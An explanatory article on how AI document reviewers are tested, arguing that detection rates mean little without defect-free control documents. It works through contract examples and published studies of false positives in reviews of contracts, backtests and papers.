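# Defect-free control documents and false-positive rates in tests of AI document review

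## How AI document review is tested

AI document review uses a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own, to find and report defects in a document. Lawyers use it on contracts, journal editors on manuscripts, and engineers on specifications and source code. An *AI reviewer* is a language model, or a system built on one, that does this work. Sometimes one model reads the whole document, and sometimes several copies of a model each read a few sections and a final step merges their notes into one report. Testers judge the report by its *flags*. A flag is an assertion that one particular defect is present, for instance that clause 9 of a contract contradicts clause 17.

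AI reviewers are hard to test on real documents because nobody knows for certain how many defects those documents contain. Testers therefore usually add defects themselves and check whether the reviewer finds them. An error added on purpose in this way is called a *planted defect*.

In an invented contract, a software company agrees to run a customer's payroll. Clause 9 caps the company's total liability "for any claim of any kind" at $200,000. Eight pages later, clause 17 makes its liability for a leak of payroll data unlimited. Each clause is fine by itself, but if a leak costs the customer $3 million, the customer's lawyers will rely on clause 17 and the company's lawyers on clause 9, and they will have to dispute which clause governs before they can address how much the company owes.

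An uncapped exception to a liability cap is ordinary drafting, and plenty of sound contracts have one. This contract is defective because clause 9 caps every claim without allowing for the exception in clause 17. Adding the words "Subject to clause 17" to the start of clause 9 fixes the defect, and nothing else needs to change. The repaired contract keeps both the cap and the unlimited liability for data leaks, but the two clauses no longer conflict.

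The repaired version of the contract is a *catch control*. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) uses this term for a document with no defect of the kind under test, so a correct review reports none. The defective contract and its control are a *matched pair* because they differ only in the defect.

### From a sound document to a score

The documents chosen for a test should resemble those the reviewer will handle in use. They should also be free of defects before anyone alters them, or the testers will not know what they are measuring. Fukui, who studied how several copies of a model review one document divided among them, used four long documents: an investment fund prospectus, a software licence and joint development agreement, a clinical platform specification, and a cloud infrastructure specification.

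The next step is to add defects. Some are local, like a fee table with a wrong total, and a reader can catch them without looking anywhere else. Others, like the clash between clauses 9 and 17, exist only in the relation between two passages. Fukui planted sixteen of these relational defects, four to a document. One closely resembles the payroll example. An indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses) has a cap of 200% in one section and an uncapped exception for data breaches in another. In the same agreement, one clause sends all disputes to the Singapore International Arbitration Centre, while another gives the Tokyo District Court exclusive jurisdiction over termination. The choice of defects determines what the score measures. A reviewer that is excellent at finding wrong totals may be very poor at finding contradictions between distant clauses, and a single score covering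 both would hide that.

Next the testers write the *answer key*, a list of the defects in each document. For the payroll contract, the one entry might read: "Clause 9 limits liability for every claim to $200,000; clause 17 makes liability for data leaks unlimited; they cannot both hold." Fukui's entries likewise name the two sections and the nature of the contradiction. An entry that just said "problem with the liability terms" would be much less useful, since almost any complaint about liability would match it. The control document's list is empty.

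The reviewer gets the defective documents and the controls with the same instruction, and isn't told which are which. It should get them in separate sessions, because a model that had both versions of the payroll contract could find the planted defect by comparing them, which nobody needs it to do in practice. Testers also tend to run the same document more than once, because a language model can produce a different report each time. For each model, Fukui collected 40 reviews of defective documents and 24 reviews of controls. Every defective document had four defects, so each model had 160 chances to find one.

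A *judge*, which may be a person or another language model, decides whether a flag in the report matches an entry in the answer key. Fukui used Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and gave it the key and one question for each defect: does the report identify this specific conflict? A report that discussed only one of the two sections did not qualify. In the payroll case, a reviewer that wrote "clause 17 exposes the company to unlimited liability" would have made a true and useful remark but missed the defect, because the remark does not connect clause 17 to clause 9.

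Small decisions at this stage can change the score. Fukui cut off every report at 8,000 characters before giving it to the judge, to limit the effect of different report lengths, so flags after that point could not count.

Fukui argues that a judge of this kind is stable because it checks a report against a fixed fact instead of rating the report's tone. That seems right about consistency, but a judge can also be consistently wrong. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) reports this problem in a simpler task, where a program compared language models' answers to factual questions with lists of accepted answers. A human check of 1,200 of the program's decisions found a false-match rate of only 1.3%, but a missed-match rate of 30.1%, where a missed match is a correct answer that the program marked wrong. More than half of the missed matches came from incomplete lists of accepted answers.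 A language model acting as judge should handle unexpected wording better than a string-matching program does, but it may still make the same mistake if the answer key describes a defect in only one way, and the test would then understate the reviewer's performance.

### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

A review for one planted defect can end in four ways. When the reviewer reads the defective payroll contract, reporting that clauses 9 and 17 conflict is a *hit*, and failing to report it is a *miss*. When the reviewer reads the control, reporting a conflict is a *false positive*, and reporting none is a *correct pass*.

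Suppose the testers build fifty matched pairs, each from a different contract but with the same kind of clash between two liability clauses. The AI reviews fifty defective contracts and fifty controls. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it raises at most one flag per contract and every flag concerns those two clauses.

| | Reviewer reports a conflict | Reviewer reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
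| Defective contracts | 45 hits | 5 misses | 50 |
| Control contracts | 15 false positives | 35 correct passes | 50 |
| Total | 60 flags | 40 reports without a flag | 100 |

The *detection rate*, also called recall or hit rate, is the share of defects that the reviewer reports. It is calculated from the top row alone and is 45 out of 50, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of controls on which the reviewer asserts a defect. It is calculated from the row below and is 15 out of 50, or 30%.

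*Precision*, calculated down a column rather than across a row, is the share of flags that are right, here 45 out of 60, or 75%. The remaining 25% is the *false share of flags*, which is what a lawyer who has just received a flag wants to know. People often confuse this number with the false-positive rate because the same 15 mistakes are the numerator of both, but the false-positive rate is the share of sound contracts that get a flag, here 30%.

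Precision also depends on how many controls the testers include. With ten controls instead of fifty, one would expect about three false positives if the reviewer behaved the same way, and precision would rise to 45 out of 48, or roughly 94%. The detection rate and the false-positive rate would not change. In actual use, the mix of defective and defect-free documents depends on *prevalence*, the share of documents in circulation that contain a defect, which is rarely as high as half for contracts.

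Real reports also do not always fit neatly into the table. A reviewer may miss the clash between clauses 9 and 17 but report a nonexistent contradiction between clauses 4 and 6. That review counts as a miss and also contains a false flag. The false flag lowers precision if the testers count every flag, but it does not change the false-positive rate, because the contract was not a control.

### Trials with no signal

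Psychologists used this arrangement long before language models existed. In a typical hearing experiment, a listener decides on each of a series of trials whether a faint sound was present. Experimenters occasionally included a misleading trial to see how the listener would respond. Galanter (1978), in *Applications of Two-Parameter Decision Theories in Psychology*, describes these early catch trials as "primarily defensive" because they exposed participants who had misunderstood the instructions or were faking, which helped the experimenter decide which data to analyze further.

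Trials without a signal later became part of the measurement. In Galanter's version of the experiment, the listener presses one key for "yes" and another for "no". If every trial includes the sound, a listener who knows this can always press "yes", even without hearing it. The experimenter therefore leaves the sound out of a fixed proportion of trials, perhaps half, in an irregular order, and records how often the listener reports a sound that was not there. Galanter calls such a report a false alarm and a correct "no" a correct rejection. These are older names for the false positive and the correct pass in document review.

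According to a profile of the hearing researcher David Green in Acoustics Today (2021), early researchers used false alarms to "correct" the count of hits, but only approximately. In the 1950s, a University of Michigan group working on electronic defence developed a fuller treatment while analysing ideal signal detectors. Radar was one natural application, since an operator has to decide whether a blip on a noisy screen is an aircraft. In *A homily on signal detection theory*, Green (2020) recalls developing the approach at Michigan with Wilson Tanner and John Swets. Signal detection theory, as it is called, measures an observer's ability to tell signal from noise separately from the observer's readiness to say "yes". Cacioli has since applied it to language models.

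The method spread well beyond hearing. In a memory test that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses as its worked example, a participant studies 25 faces and then sees them again mixed with 25 new ones. The participant recognises 21 of the studied faces and mistakes 4 of the new ones for studied faces, for a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. With contracts in place of faces, these results would form the same table as the one above, but with smaller numbers.

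### When a flag is a false positive

When a listener presses "yes" on a trial without a sound, the answer is simply wrong. An AI reviewer's flag on a control contract is harder to score because it has content beyond "yes". The reviewer may write half a page, and much of it may be true, sensible, or beside the point. Testers have to sort this material before they can count false positives.

Suppose the reviewer reads the control version of the payroll contract and writes, "Clause 9 limits liability for data leaks to $200,000, but clause 17 makes it unlimited." This is a *false defect claim*, the straightforward kind of false positive. Clause 9 in the control opens with "Subject to clause 17", so the two clauses don't contradict each other, as anyone can confirm by reading them.

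The same report might correctly point out that the contract spells "licence" in two different ways. This is a *trivial complaint* because nobody will lose money or go to court over it, and it has nothing to do with the kind of defect under test. A catch control only has to be free of that kind of defect. Fukui's controls work this way too, since a correct review of one only has to avoid reporting contradictions between sections. A reviewer that makes many spelling remarks may be a nuisance to work with, and testers who care about this can count them, but including them in the false positives would treat true remarks as errors.

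The reviewer might also object that $200,000 is too low a limit for a company that holds payroll data. The customer's lawyer would probably agree and the company's lawyer would not, but neither would be misreading the contract, so the objection is a *matter of taste*, or at least of negotiating position. "The limit is low" is therefore advice. But "The limit is so low that clause 9 is void" is a claim about the law, and if that claim is false, the reviewer has reported a defect that the contract does not have. Whether that counts as a false positive depends on whether the test covers legal validity or only contradictions.

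The hardest flag to handle is a correct one that the testers did not expect. For example, clause 12 of a payroll contract might give the customer 30 days to report a billing error, while a schedule at the back gives 14. The testers did not plant this conflict, but overlooked it in the template they started from. A judge that works only from the answer key will find no matching entry and mark the flag as false, even though the reviewer has found a *true defect missing from the answer key*, of exactly the kind being tested. Only someone who reads both passages in the contract can correct this mistake. The testers then have to add the defect to the key or remove it from the contract, for both versions in the matched pair, because both came from the same template. The contract used as a control is not defect-free until they remove the conflict.

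## Why a detection rate means little without defect-free controls

One AI reviewer may report the clash between clauses 9 and 17 because it compared them and found that they cannot both hold. Another may report it because it flags liability clauses in nearly every contract. Both score a hit on the defective payroll contract. Testing them on more defective contracts doesn't help tell them apart, since both score a hit on each one.

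The two reviewers give different results on the repaired contract. It still has a liability cap and an uncapped exception, so the reviewer that flags such clauses out of habit flags them again, while the reviewer that compares them finds nothing to report. The share of controls that a reviewer flags therefore estimates how often it would have flagged the defective contracts without noticing the defect. In the invented test of fifty pairs, the 90% detection rate suggests real skill because the false-positive rate is only 30%, but it would be almost no evidence of skill if the false-positive rate were 88%.

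Two extreme reviewers make this plain. One reports a conflict in every contract, so its detection rate is 100% and so is its false-positive rate. The other never reports anything and scores 0% on both. Neither has to read the contract. A test made up only of defective contracts gives full marks to the reviewer that flags everything, and a test made up only of controls gives full marks to the one that stays silent. Only a test with both kinds of contract exposes them, because each then flags sound and defective contracts equally often. (A reviewer that tossed a coin would score about 50% on both.)

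A strict answer key reduces this problem but does not remove the need for controls. If a hit requires the reviewer to name both conflicting clauses, as in Fukui's test, general suspicion is not enough, because a contract with forty clauses has 780 pairs of clauses, too many to list in a usable report. But a reviewer with a stock objection to liability caps will still name the right pair without checking whether the two clauses conflict.

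In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) gave language models answers that cited internet technical standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. A model scored a hit only if it named the outdated standard and gave its replacement as the reason. As a control, they kept the same answer but dated the question before the newer standard existed, which made the citation correct. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model, caught 42 of 48 outdated citations but also flagged 43 of the 48 correct ones. In a later run on the same 48 replacements, Claude Opus 4.5 caught only 37 but flagged just 3 of the correct citations. Qwen is the better reviewer by detection rate alone, but its answers seem to have depended little on the dates. With two worked examples in the prompt, Qwen flagged only 5 of the 48 correct citations.

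### Sound and rigged backtests

*Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this problem. A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past prices, and there are many ways to make a poor strategy look good in one. For example, the program may use prices that a trader could not have known yet, which is called look-ahead, or leave out companies that later went bankrupt. The benchmark has 48 matched pairs, six for each of eight classes of flaw, and presents every backtest both as code and in prose.

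The sound versions contain the safeguards that a careful analyst would write, such as realistic trading costs and a gap between the data used to fit the strategy and the data used to test it. In one pair, the sound code delays each trading signal by one step, while the rigged code takes its signal from a future return. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the main model in the study, flagged the rigged version and cited the right lines. It also flagged the sound version for leaking data, with a stated confidence of 0.85, and cited the lines that prevent the leak. Someone who saw only that second result might well have thought it was correct.

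Ulesov and colleagues tested DeepSeek with three prompts. The open prompt gave no list of possible flaws, the closed prompt gave one, and the clean-aware prompt added that sound backtests are common.

| Prompt | Form | Rigged backtests detected (of 48) | Sound backtests flagged (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Prose | 39 | 18 |
| Open | Code | 35 | 45 |
| Closed | Prose | 48 | 1 |
| Closed | Code | 48 | 10 |
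| Clean-aware | Prose | 48 | 0 |
| Clean-aware | Code | 48 | 0 |

With the open prompt, DeepSeek detected 73% of the rigged code and flagged 94% of the sound code. A team relying on it would have spent more time on sound strategies than on rigged ones. Its misses were also concentrated in certain types of defect. It found all six cases of look-ahead in code, but only one of the six in which the program prepared its data using the whole period, including the part reserved for testing.

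The two lower pairs of rows matter more here. Once DeepSeek had the list of flaws, it detected every rigged backtest. Telling it that sound backtests are common then cut its false positives on code from 10 to none. Detection rates alone would have shown no difference between the two prompts.

The detection rate alone would also have ranked the models badly. On code with the clean-aware prompt, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini all detected 48 out of 48. DeepSeek flagged none of the controls, GPT-4.1 mini flagged 8 (17%), and GPT-4o mini flagged 38 (79%). Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite detected 42 and flagged no controls. By detection rate, Gemini comes last and GPT-4o mini ties for first, but few people who had seen the control results would choose GPT-4o mini over Gemini.

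Changing DeepSeek's assigned role in the prompt had a similar effect. As an "auditor" it flagged none of the 48 sound code versions, as a "quant reviewer" 1, as a "skeptical reviewer" 5, and as a "risk manager" 6. It caught all 48 flawed versions in every role except risk manager, where it caught 46. The two more suspicious roles accounted for 11 of the 12 false positives and found no additional flaws, though the other roles had already left none to find.

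Ignoring the flags a model is less confident about gives poor protection against false positives. Ulesov and colleagues looked at the 281 audits with the highest confidence, all above 0.85, and found that 35% of the judgments on sound backtests in that group were still false positives. They also report that DeepSeek was less confident on average in the two suspicious roles (0.93 and 0.91, against 0.95 in the other two), and conclude that a confidence filter would remove the better roles' flags first. Their averages seem to suggest the opposite, because the worse roles had the lower confidence, but averages over whole roles don't show how a filter would treat individual flags.

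A detection rate also does not measure whether the proposed fixes are right. With the clean-aware prompt, DeepSeek pointed to the right lines in all 48 rigged code versions, but in six of them it proposed a fix that did not match the flaw.

The benchmark is small and artificial. Ulesov and colleagues wrote the pairs from a fixed set of strategy templates and didn't collect any backtests from real analysts. With six examples per class of flaw, one changed answer moves the rate for that class by 17 percentage points. Each audit was a single call to a model. The team prepared a comparison with human reviewers but did not complete it. The models are also light and inexpensive, and GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so the 79% is weak evidence about the best reviewers available at the end of 2026. But three reviewers can share a perfect detection rate and differ enormously on the controls, and that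 finding applies beyond this benchmark. The team also ran a simple keyword program for comparison, which is a useful check on the controls. It flagged all 48 sound code versions and only 12 of the rigged ones, because careful code is full of the terms it searched for.

### Reviews of the same paper, sound and unsound

A peer review of a scientific paper is harder to score than a backtest audit because it mixes praise, questions and complaints about many things, and almost every review criticises something. A tester who reads only reviews of flawed papers may see criticism of the experiments and conclude that the reviewer noticed the flaw. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) therefore measures how much the review changes when a sound paper becomes unsound.

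GPT-4o-mini was instructed to break the reasoning in 133 papers accepted at major AI and language-processing conferences, producing 391 altered versions. Some edits overstated a finding, for example by changing a claim that a system beat certain earlier methods to a claim that it "outperforms all existing models". Others added an invented result to a conclusion, or weakened a number in a table so that the conclusion no longer followed. Three researchers checked 92 of the altered papers and judged that about 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness.

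As a further control, Dycke and Gurevych made 540 versions with harmless edits, such as British instead of American spelling, passive instead of active sentences, small grammatical mistakes, or a different layout. An AI reviewer may write a rather different review after any change to the text, even a spelling change, and anyone comparing only the original and unsound versions would attribute that difference to the flaw. The flaw has an effect of its own only if the unsound versions change the reviews more than the harmless ones do.

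The precaution was necessary because the reviews differed even when the edits were harmless. In a sample of 48 papers, Dycke and Gurevych compared the review of each original with the reviews of its harmlessly edited versions. Depending on the system, only 27% to 57% of the distinct statements in a pair of reviews appeared in both.

The main comparison used three measures: the number of comments on matters of research logic, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. Twelve reviewing systems took part, some of them general language models with a reviewing prompt and others built or trained specially for peer review. For none of them did the unsound edits have a significantly different effect from the harmless edits on any of the three measures. One system came close on the share of positive statements, with a p-value of 0.011, but this rose to 0.068 after a correction for the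 number of systems tested. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of edit really had the same effect, and the study's threshold was 0.05.)

That result is worrying, but "no significant effect" means only that Dycke and Gurevych could not distinguish any effect of the flaws from the ordinary variation between reviews. They compared average reviews and did not check each one for the specific error, so the result does not rule out that some reviews mentioned a planted flaw. For example, a review that replaced one complaint about the experiments with a correct complaint about the planted flaw would have contained the same number of comments.

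They did check that their measures could detect a reviewer that notices flaws. They took GPT-4o-mini's reviews of the original papers and paraphrased them for each altered version. For the unsound versions, they also added a comment on the flaw and lowered the score. This artificial reviewer showed a clear effect on all three measures, but the effect was easy to detect because the reviews were paraphrases. After a harmless edit, 96% of the statements stayed the same, so there was very little other variation to obscure the effect. The measures might well have missed a real reviewer that caught, say, one flaw in ten and otherwise varied as much as these systems did. The paper's title is therefore somewhat stronger than its evidence, although the evidence does rule out the consistent response to flaws that one would want from a peer reviewer.

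The systems are also old. Between May and July 2025, Dycke and Gurevych ran GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, and one of the specially trained systems was based on Llama 2, from 2023. Newer models clearly respond to flaws of a similar kind. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers and planted one methodological flaw in each, changing about 2% of the text. They showed Anthropic's Opus 5 the sound and flawed versions together, in both orders, and it chose the sound one both times for 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. Guessing would give 25%.

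In practice a reviewer sees only one version. When Opus 5 rated each proposal in a sample of 1,000 pairs separately, from 0 to 100, the sound version got the higher rating in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This still does not give a false-positive rate, because Opus 5 never had to decide whether a proposal was acceptable. A model that gave every sound proposal 45 points and every tampered one 40 would rank every pair correctly, but with a pass mark of 50 it would reject every proposal, sound or tampered.

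### Are false alarms cheap to dismiss?

False alarms sometimes do little harm, because a person can dismiss a wrong flag in seconds, but some take more knowledge to dismiss. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of how software developers answer review comments by AI agents, describes an agent that raised a grammar issue in a message. The developer replied that the message already used the singular, which ended the exchange. In another case, the agent warned that a change had removed required setup steps and would break the build. The developer answered that those steps had never existed, but only someone who knows the project well could give that answer quickly.

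Answering false alarms takes time, even when each reply is quick. With the open prompt, DeepSeek would have started about 94 needless discussions for every 100 sound backtests submitted as code. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39% of developers said that AI review produced too many comments, and some of the unsound comments were only subtly wrong, which makes them slower to dismiss. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested AI review of hardware designs, calls the rejection of correct designs "the failure most likely to make a reviewer unusable".

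Defect-free controls are needed even when false alarms do little harm. How serious a false alarm is compared with a missed defect depends on the work, and a team checking a nuclear safety specification may accept many false alarms. But even if dismissing a wrong flag took no time, Qwen's 42 catches out of 48 would be no evidence that it had compared any dates. And if the AI reviewer flags every document, so that a person has to check them all, it hasn't saved that person any work, whatever its detection rate.

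### Ranked lists of candidate errors

A more serious objection is that testers can stop a reviewer from flagging everything by limiting how much it may flag. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) did this in *FLAWS*, using 713 flawed versions of papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. Each version contained one error that a language model had inserted to undermine a central claim. The reviewer could return at most ten passages of limited length, ranked by how serious their errors were. GPT 5 did best. The inserted error was in its first passage 9% of the time, in its first three 19% of the time and in its first ten 39% of the time. These figures are low partly because Xi and colleagues discarded errors that the model that inserted them could find again.

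The limit of ten short passages prevents a reviewer from finding the error by marking the whole of a long paper, so a score of 39% is evidence that GPT 5 can locate errors. The test is close to the right one for someone who already knows that a paper contains a serious error and wants to know where to look first.

Most people who use an AI reviewer want to find out whether a paper has a serious error at all. FLAWS can't test this because every paper in it has an inserted error. Two reviewers that both include the error among their ten passages in 39% of these papers get the same FLAWS score, even if, given a sound paper, one returns an empty list and the other reports ten errors.

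Adding sound papers to the test would not help if the testers required every reviewer to name exactly *k* passages. Every reviewer would wrongly flag *k* passages in each sound paper and so have a false-positive rate of 100%, however well it could tell sound papers from flawed ones. The test would show how each reviewer ranks passages by suspicion, but not whether it can recognize when a paper has no flaws.

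FLAWS limits how many passages a reviewer can name but doesn't require a set number, so the score depends partly on how readily each model flags passages. GPT 5 and DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 typically named nine, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 about five, and Gemini 2.5 Pro four. When only the first three passages counted, DeepSeek and Gemini found almost the same share of errors, 16.3% and 15.7%. When up to ten counted, DeepSeek found 35.2% and Gemini 19.8%, largely because Gemini had usually stopped after four. Without knowing whether DeepSeek would also name nine passages in a sound paper, nobody can tell whether its lead comes from better judgment or just from more guesses.

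Counting the passages that missed the inserted error doesn't give the number of false positives, because some may point to genuine mistakes in the original paper. GPT 5 named roughly 6,100 passages across the benchmark, and at least one matched the inserted error in 279 of the 713 flawed versions.

A test can keep the ranked list and still measure false alarms. *OptArgus* (2026) describes a system for finding mistakes in mathematical optimization models written by AI, and includes a run on 484 cases with no mistakes. It reports how often the list of findings was empty and how many findings it contained on average. Both numbers are useful because two systems can report nothing on the same share of these cases but produce very different numbers of false findings on the rest.

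Xi and colleagues could do something similar with the original, unmodified papers, using the same prompt and limit of ten. They would have to explicitly allow an empty list, since their prompt implies that there are errors to find. They would also have to check the papers for serious errors first, since acceptance by a conference doesn't guarantee there are none.

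## What makes a document defect-free

Testers may treat a document as defect-free because a conference accepted it, but that is fairly weak evidence. They can also remove a defect they planted, run a program on test inputs, prove that a design meets its specification, or look up the answer in the publisher's records. None of these methods shows that a document has no defects at all, and even showing that it lacks the one kind being tested is harder than it sounds.

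### Where controls come from

Testers who repair a planted defect know exactly what was wrong and can check that the repair fixes it. The rest of the document stays the same, so an AI reviewer can't use length, style or subject to tell the repaired version from the defective one. But the repair leaves other defects in place. In the payroll contract, adding "Subject to clause 17" to clause 9 does not resolve the two conflicting deadlines for reporting a billing error. A repair can also create a defect. If clause 2 gives clause 9 priority over every other clause, the added words contradict clause 2.

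Testers can also plant a defect in a copy of an existing document and keep the unedited original as the control. This avoids the risk of a faulty repair, and the control is a text written for actual use. Its soundness depends on earlier reviewers, though, who usually had a different job. Peer reviewers decide whether a paper deserves publication, and a company's lawyers want terms their client can accept, but neither group certifies that no two passages conflict.

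Software and hardware designs allow a stricter check. A simulation runs the design on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. It can miss defects that those inputs don't trigger. For example, a payroll program might calculate a thousand test payslips correctly but underpay anyone who leaves mid-month, if no test payslip covers that case. A test that relied on this simulation would count an AI reviewer's report of the bug as a false positive. In hardware review, an audit has found incorrect labels that were based on simulation. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, but it only shows that the program matches its specification, so a proven program will still pay the wrong amount if the specification has the wrong overtime rate.

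An authority's decision can settle some questions about a document. The Internet Engineering Task Force issues internet standards and related guidance as numbered documents called RFCs, and the RFCs' publisher keeps an index of which ones replaced which. Shah and colleagues used this index as the answer key for their test of outdated citations, so they didn't need anyone to label the answers. The index settles very little else about an RFC. For example, it doesn't show whether the technical content is right.

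Shah and colleagues had first tried a field without such an index, the regulation of rooftop solar power in India. An AI system extracted the links between old and new clauses from 111 regulatory documents, and an AI assistant drafted the answer key. People who checked the key reached a different outcome in 18 of 60 candidate cases and judged only 57% of the supposedly correct answers they checked to be correct. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 37 of the 42 answers that served as controls in one condition, but the key was too unreliable to determine how many of those objections were mistaken. The researchers rightly kept these results out of their main findings.

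### Errors in published papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. GPT-5 listed candidate mistakes in one pass and tried to remove the false ones in another. Its instructions covered only mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula, a miscalculated table or a reference to the wrong figure, and excluded matters of taste such as novelty. It flagged at least one possible mistake in all but 19 of the papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper.

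The team then checked 316 flags in 60 of the papers by hand and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. GPT-5 flagged this error without a search tool, so it must have used information about the dataset from its training. A tester who only proofread this paper before using it as a control would probably have missed the error.

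The 83% figure calls for caution because all 60 papers came from those in which GPT-5 had flagged a potentially serious mistake. The study's own authors also checked the flags, and they saw each one before deciding whether the paper contained a mistake. But even if only half the flags across the whole collection were right, the average paper would contain more than two mistakes. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, which matter less for a test of serious errors, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on where they appeared, had at least one flag that GPT-5 rated as potentially serious.

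GPT-5 also misses many mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 in copies of five papers that team members had co-written, and GPT-5 found 60% of them on average over three runs. The team ignored any mistakes already in the papers, which is reasonable for a detection rate because nobody knew how many there were. If GPT-5 finds natural mistakes about as often, testers who use it to clean their controls will leave about two in five behind.

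An answer key built from real errors has the same problem. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Those acknowledgments are good evidence for the 91 errors but no evidence about the rest of each paper. The study nevertheless scored every flag that didn't match one of those errors as false. By that count, OpenAI's o3, the best model in the study, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its flags were right.

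Son and colleagues warn in their appendix that the annotations may miss some true errors. An author's note may name one theorem but omit later results that depend on it, or the paper may contain a smaller, unrelated error. They recommend that an expert recheck the flags. They had experts do this for the o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flags on four papers, and the experts found one unannotated error that was probably genuine. A chemistry paper gave a surface area in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres, which made it 10,000 times too small.

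Son and colleagues conclude from these case studies that such finds are very unlikely. Four papers are weak evidence for that, and Bianchi and colleagues confirmed 83% of GPT-5's flags. The two results may be compatible, since GPT-5 is a newer model, had a second pass to remove false flags, and was looking for small mistakes as well as serious ones. The experts also showed that many of o3's objections were misunderstandings. For example, o3 flagged two acid concentrations as contradictory, but one was the concentration before mixing and the other was the concentration after. It is safest to treat the 6.1% as a lower limit on o3's precision.

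A control has to be sound in the exact form the reviewer receives, with its symbols intact and its appendices attached. In the same case studies, the team converted one mathematics paper from PDF to text, and the conversion dropped some symbols from an integral. Both models correctly found the resulting errors in the text but attributed them to the paper. With a better conversion, o3 reported no errors in that paper, although its authors had withdrawn it because of a hidden assumption. In another case, o3 reported that a chemistry paper lacked a comparison with earlier materials, but the comparison was in a supplement that o3 had not received.

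### True findings scored as false

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had people look at flags that an automatic label had counted as false positives. They took questions and source passages and changed one fact in the passages, such as turning a 48% rise in basketball attendance into 35%. Three models wrote answers from the altered passages. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then reviewed each answer against the original passages and reported any factual error.

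Answers were labelled defective if they repeated the altered fact and sound if they avoided it. The reviewers flagged answers labelled sound in 209 of 1,087 reviews, an apparent false-positive rate of about 19%. Selvam and Ghosh then examined 25 of these apparent false positives. In 22, the reviewer had found a different, real error. In 2, the label was wrong because the answer had repeated the altered fact, and 1 case was unclear.

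One answer discussed how recent changes at the SEC, the US securities regulator, affected the way companies report leases. It did not repeat the altered fact, but it credited the SEC with the effects of an accounting rule from a different body, the FASB. Grok correctly flagged this error. The label recorded only whether the answer repeated one particular false claim, while the reviewer was instructed to flag any error.

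The experiment seems to have produced many of these extra errors. Of the 209 flags, 176 fell on answers that declined to answer, called the evidence insufficient or reported that the passages disagreed. Such an answer may be sensible for someone who has read altered passages, but it can be false about the originals. Only one person judged the 25 cases, using a strict reading that counts those answers as errors. The cases were selected to explain the flags, not to estimate a rate. The audit therefore shows that the 19% cannot be used as a false-positive rate, but it does not rule out false alarms by these reviewers.

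*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written in Korean by an AI model, with five planted errors in each. A program compared the reviewers' flags with the list of 150 planted errors and counted every other flag as false, even if it correctly reported a defect that was there before the errors were planted. Song acknowledges this and says that nobody checked the unmatched flags by hand.

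The precision figures are therefore hard to interpret. GPT-5.4, when also given the original request for each document, found 38.4% of the planted errors with a precision of 28.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, found 20.0% with a precision of 35.1%. Because GPT-5.4 found nearly twice as many planted errors, it may well have found more of the unplanted ones too, and each of those lowers its precision. Or it may simply have made more unfounded complaints. The scores cannot distinguish these two explanations.

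Overlooked defects in control documents can badly distort a comparison between reviewers. Suppose 50 contracts serve as controls, but 20 of them contain a conflict that the testers missed. Reviewer A finds 80% of such conflicts and wrongly flags 10% of the sound contracts. Reviewer B finds 30% and wrongly flags 20%, so it is worse on both counts. Assume for simplicity that neither raises an unfounded flag on a contract with an overlooked conflict. A then flags 16 of the 20 contracts with a conflict and 3 of the 30 sound ones, for a measured false-positive rate of 38%. B flags 6 of each, for a measured rate of 24%, so anyone who trusted the labels would choose B.

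In general, if a share *h* of the controls contains an overlooked defect, a reviewer that finds such defects at rate *d* and wrongly flags truly sound documents at rate *f* has a measured false-positive rate of

$$m = (1-h)f + hd.$$

The measured rate rises with *d*, so finding more defects makes a reviewer look worse. A perfect reviewer would have a measured false-positive rate of *h*. In the example, A looks worse than B once more than one control in six has an overlooked conflict. A much smaller share still raises a good reviewer's measured rate. If a reviewer wrongly flags 2% of sound documents and finds 90% of overlooked defects, its measured rate rises from 2% to 6.4% when 5% of the controls have overlooked defects.

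### Controls that are too easy

A defect-free control can still give a misleading result. For example, if the testers use only contracts whose liability cap has no exceptions, a reviewer that automatically objects to every uncapped exception would pass all of these controls, even though it fails on the repaired payroll contract.

Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem in medical testing in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978). They warned that a test may get "falsely high values" for its ability to confirm or rule out a disease unless the study includes a broad enough range of both sick and healthy people. They blamed such flaws for the early optimism about two tests that later disappointed, including one for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein in the blood. Researchers now call this problem *spectrum bias* or the *spectrum effect*.

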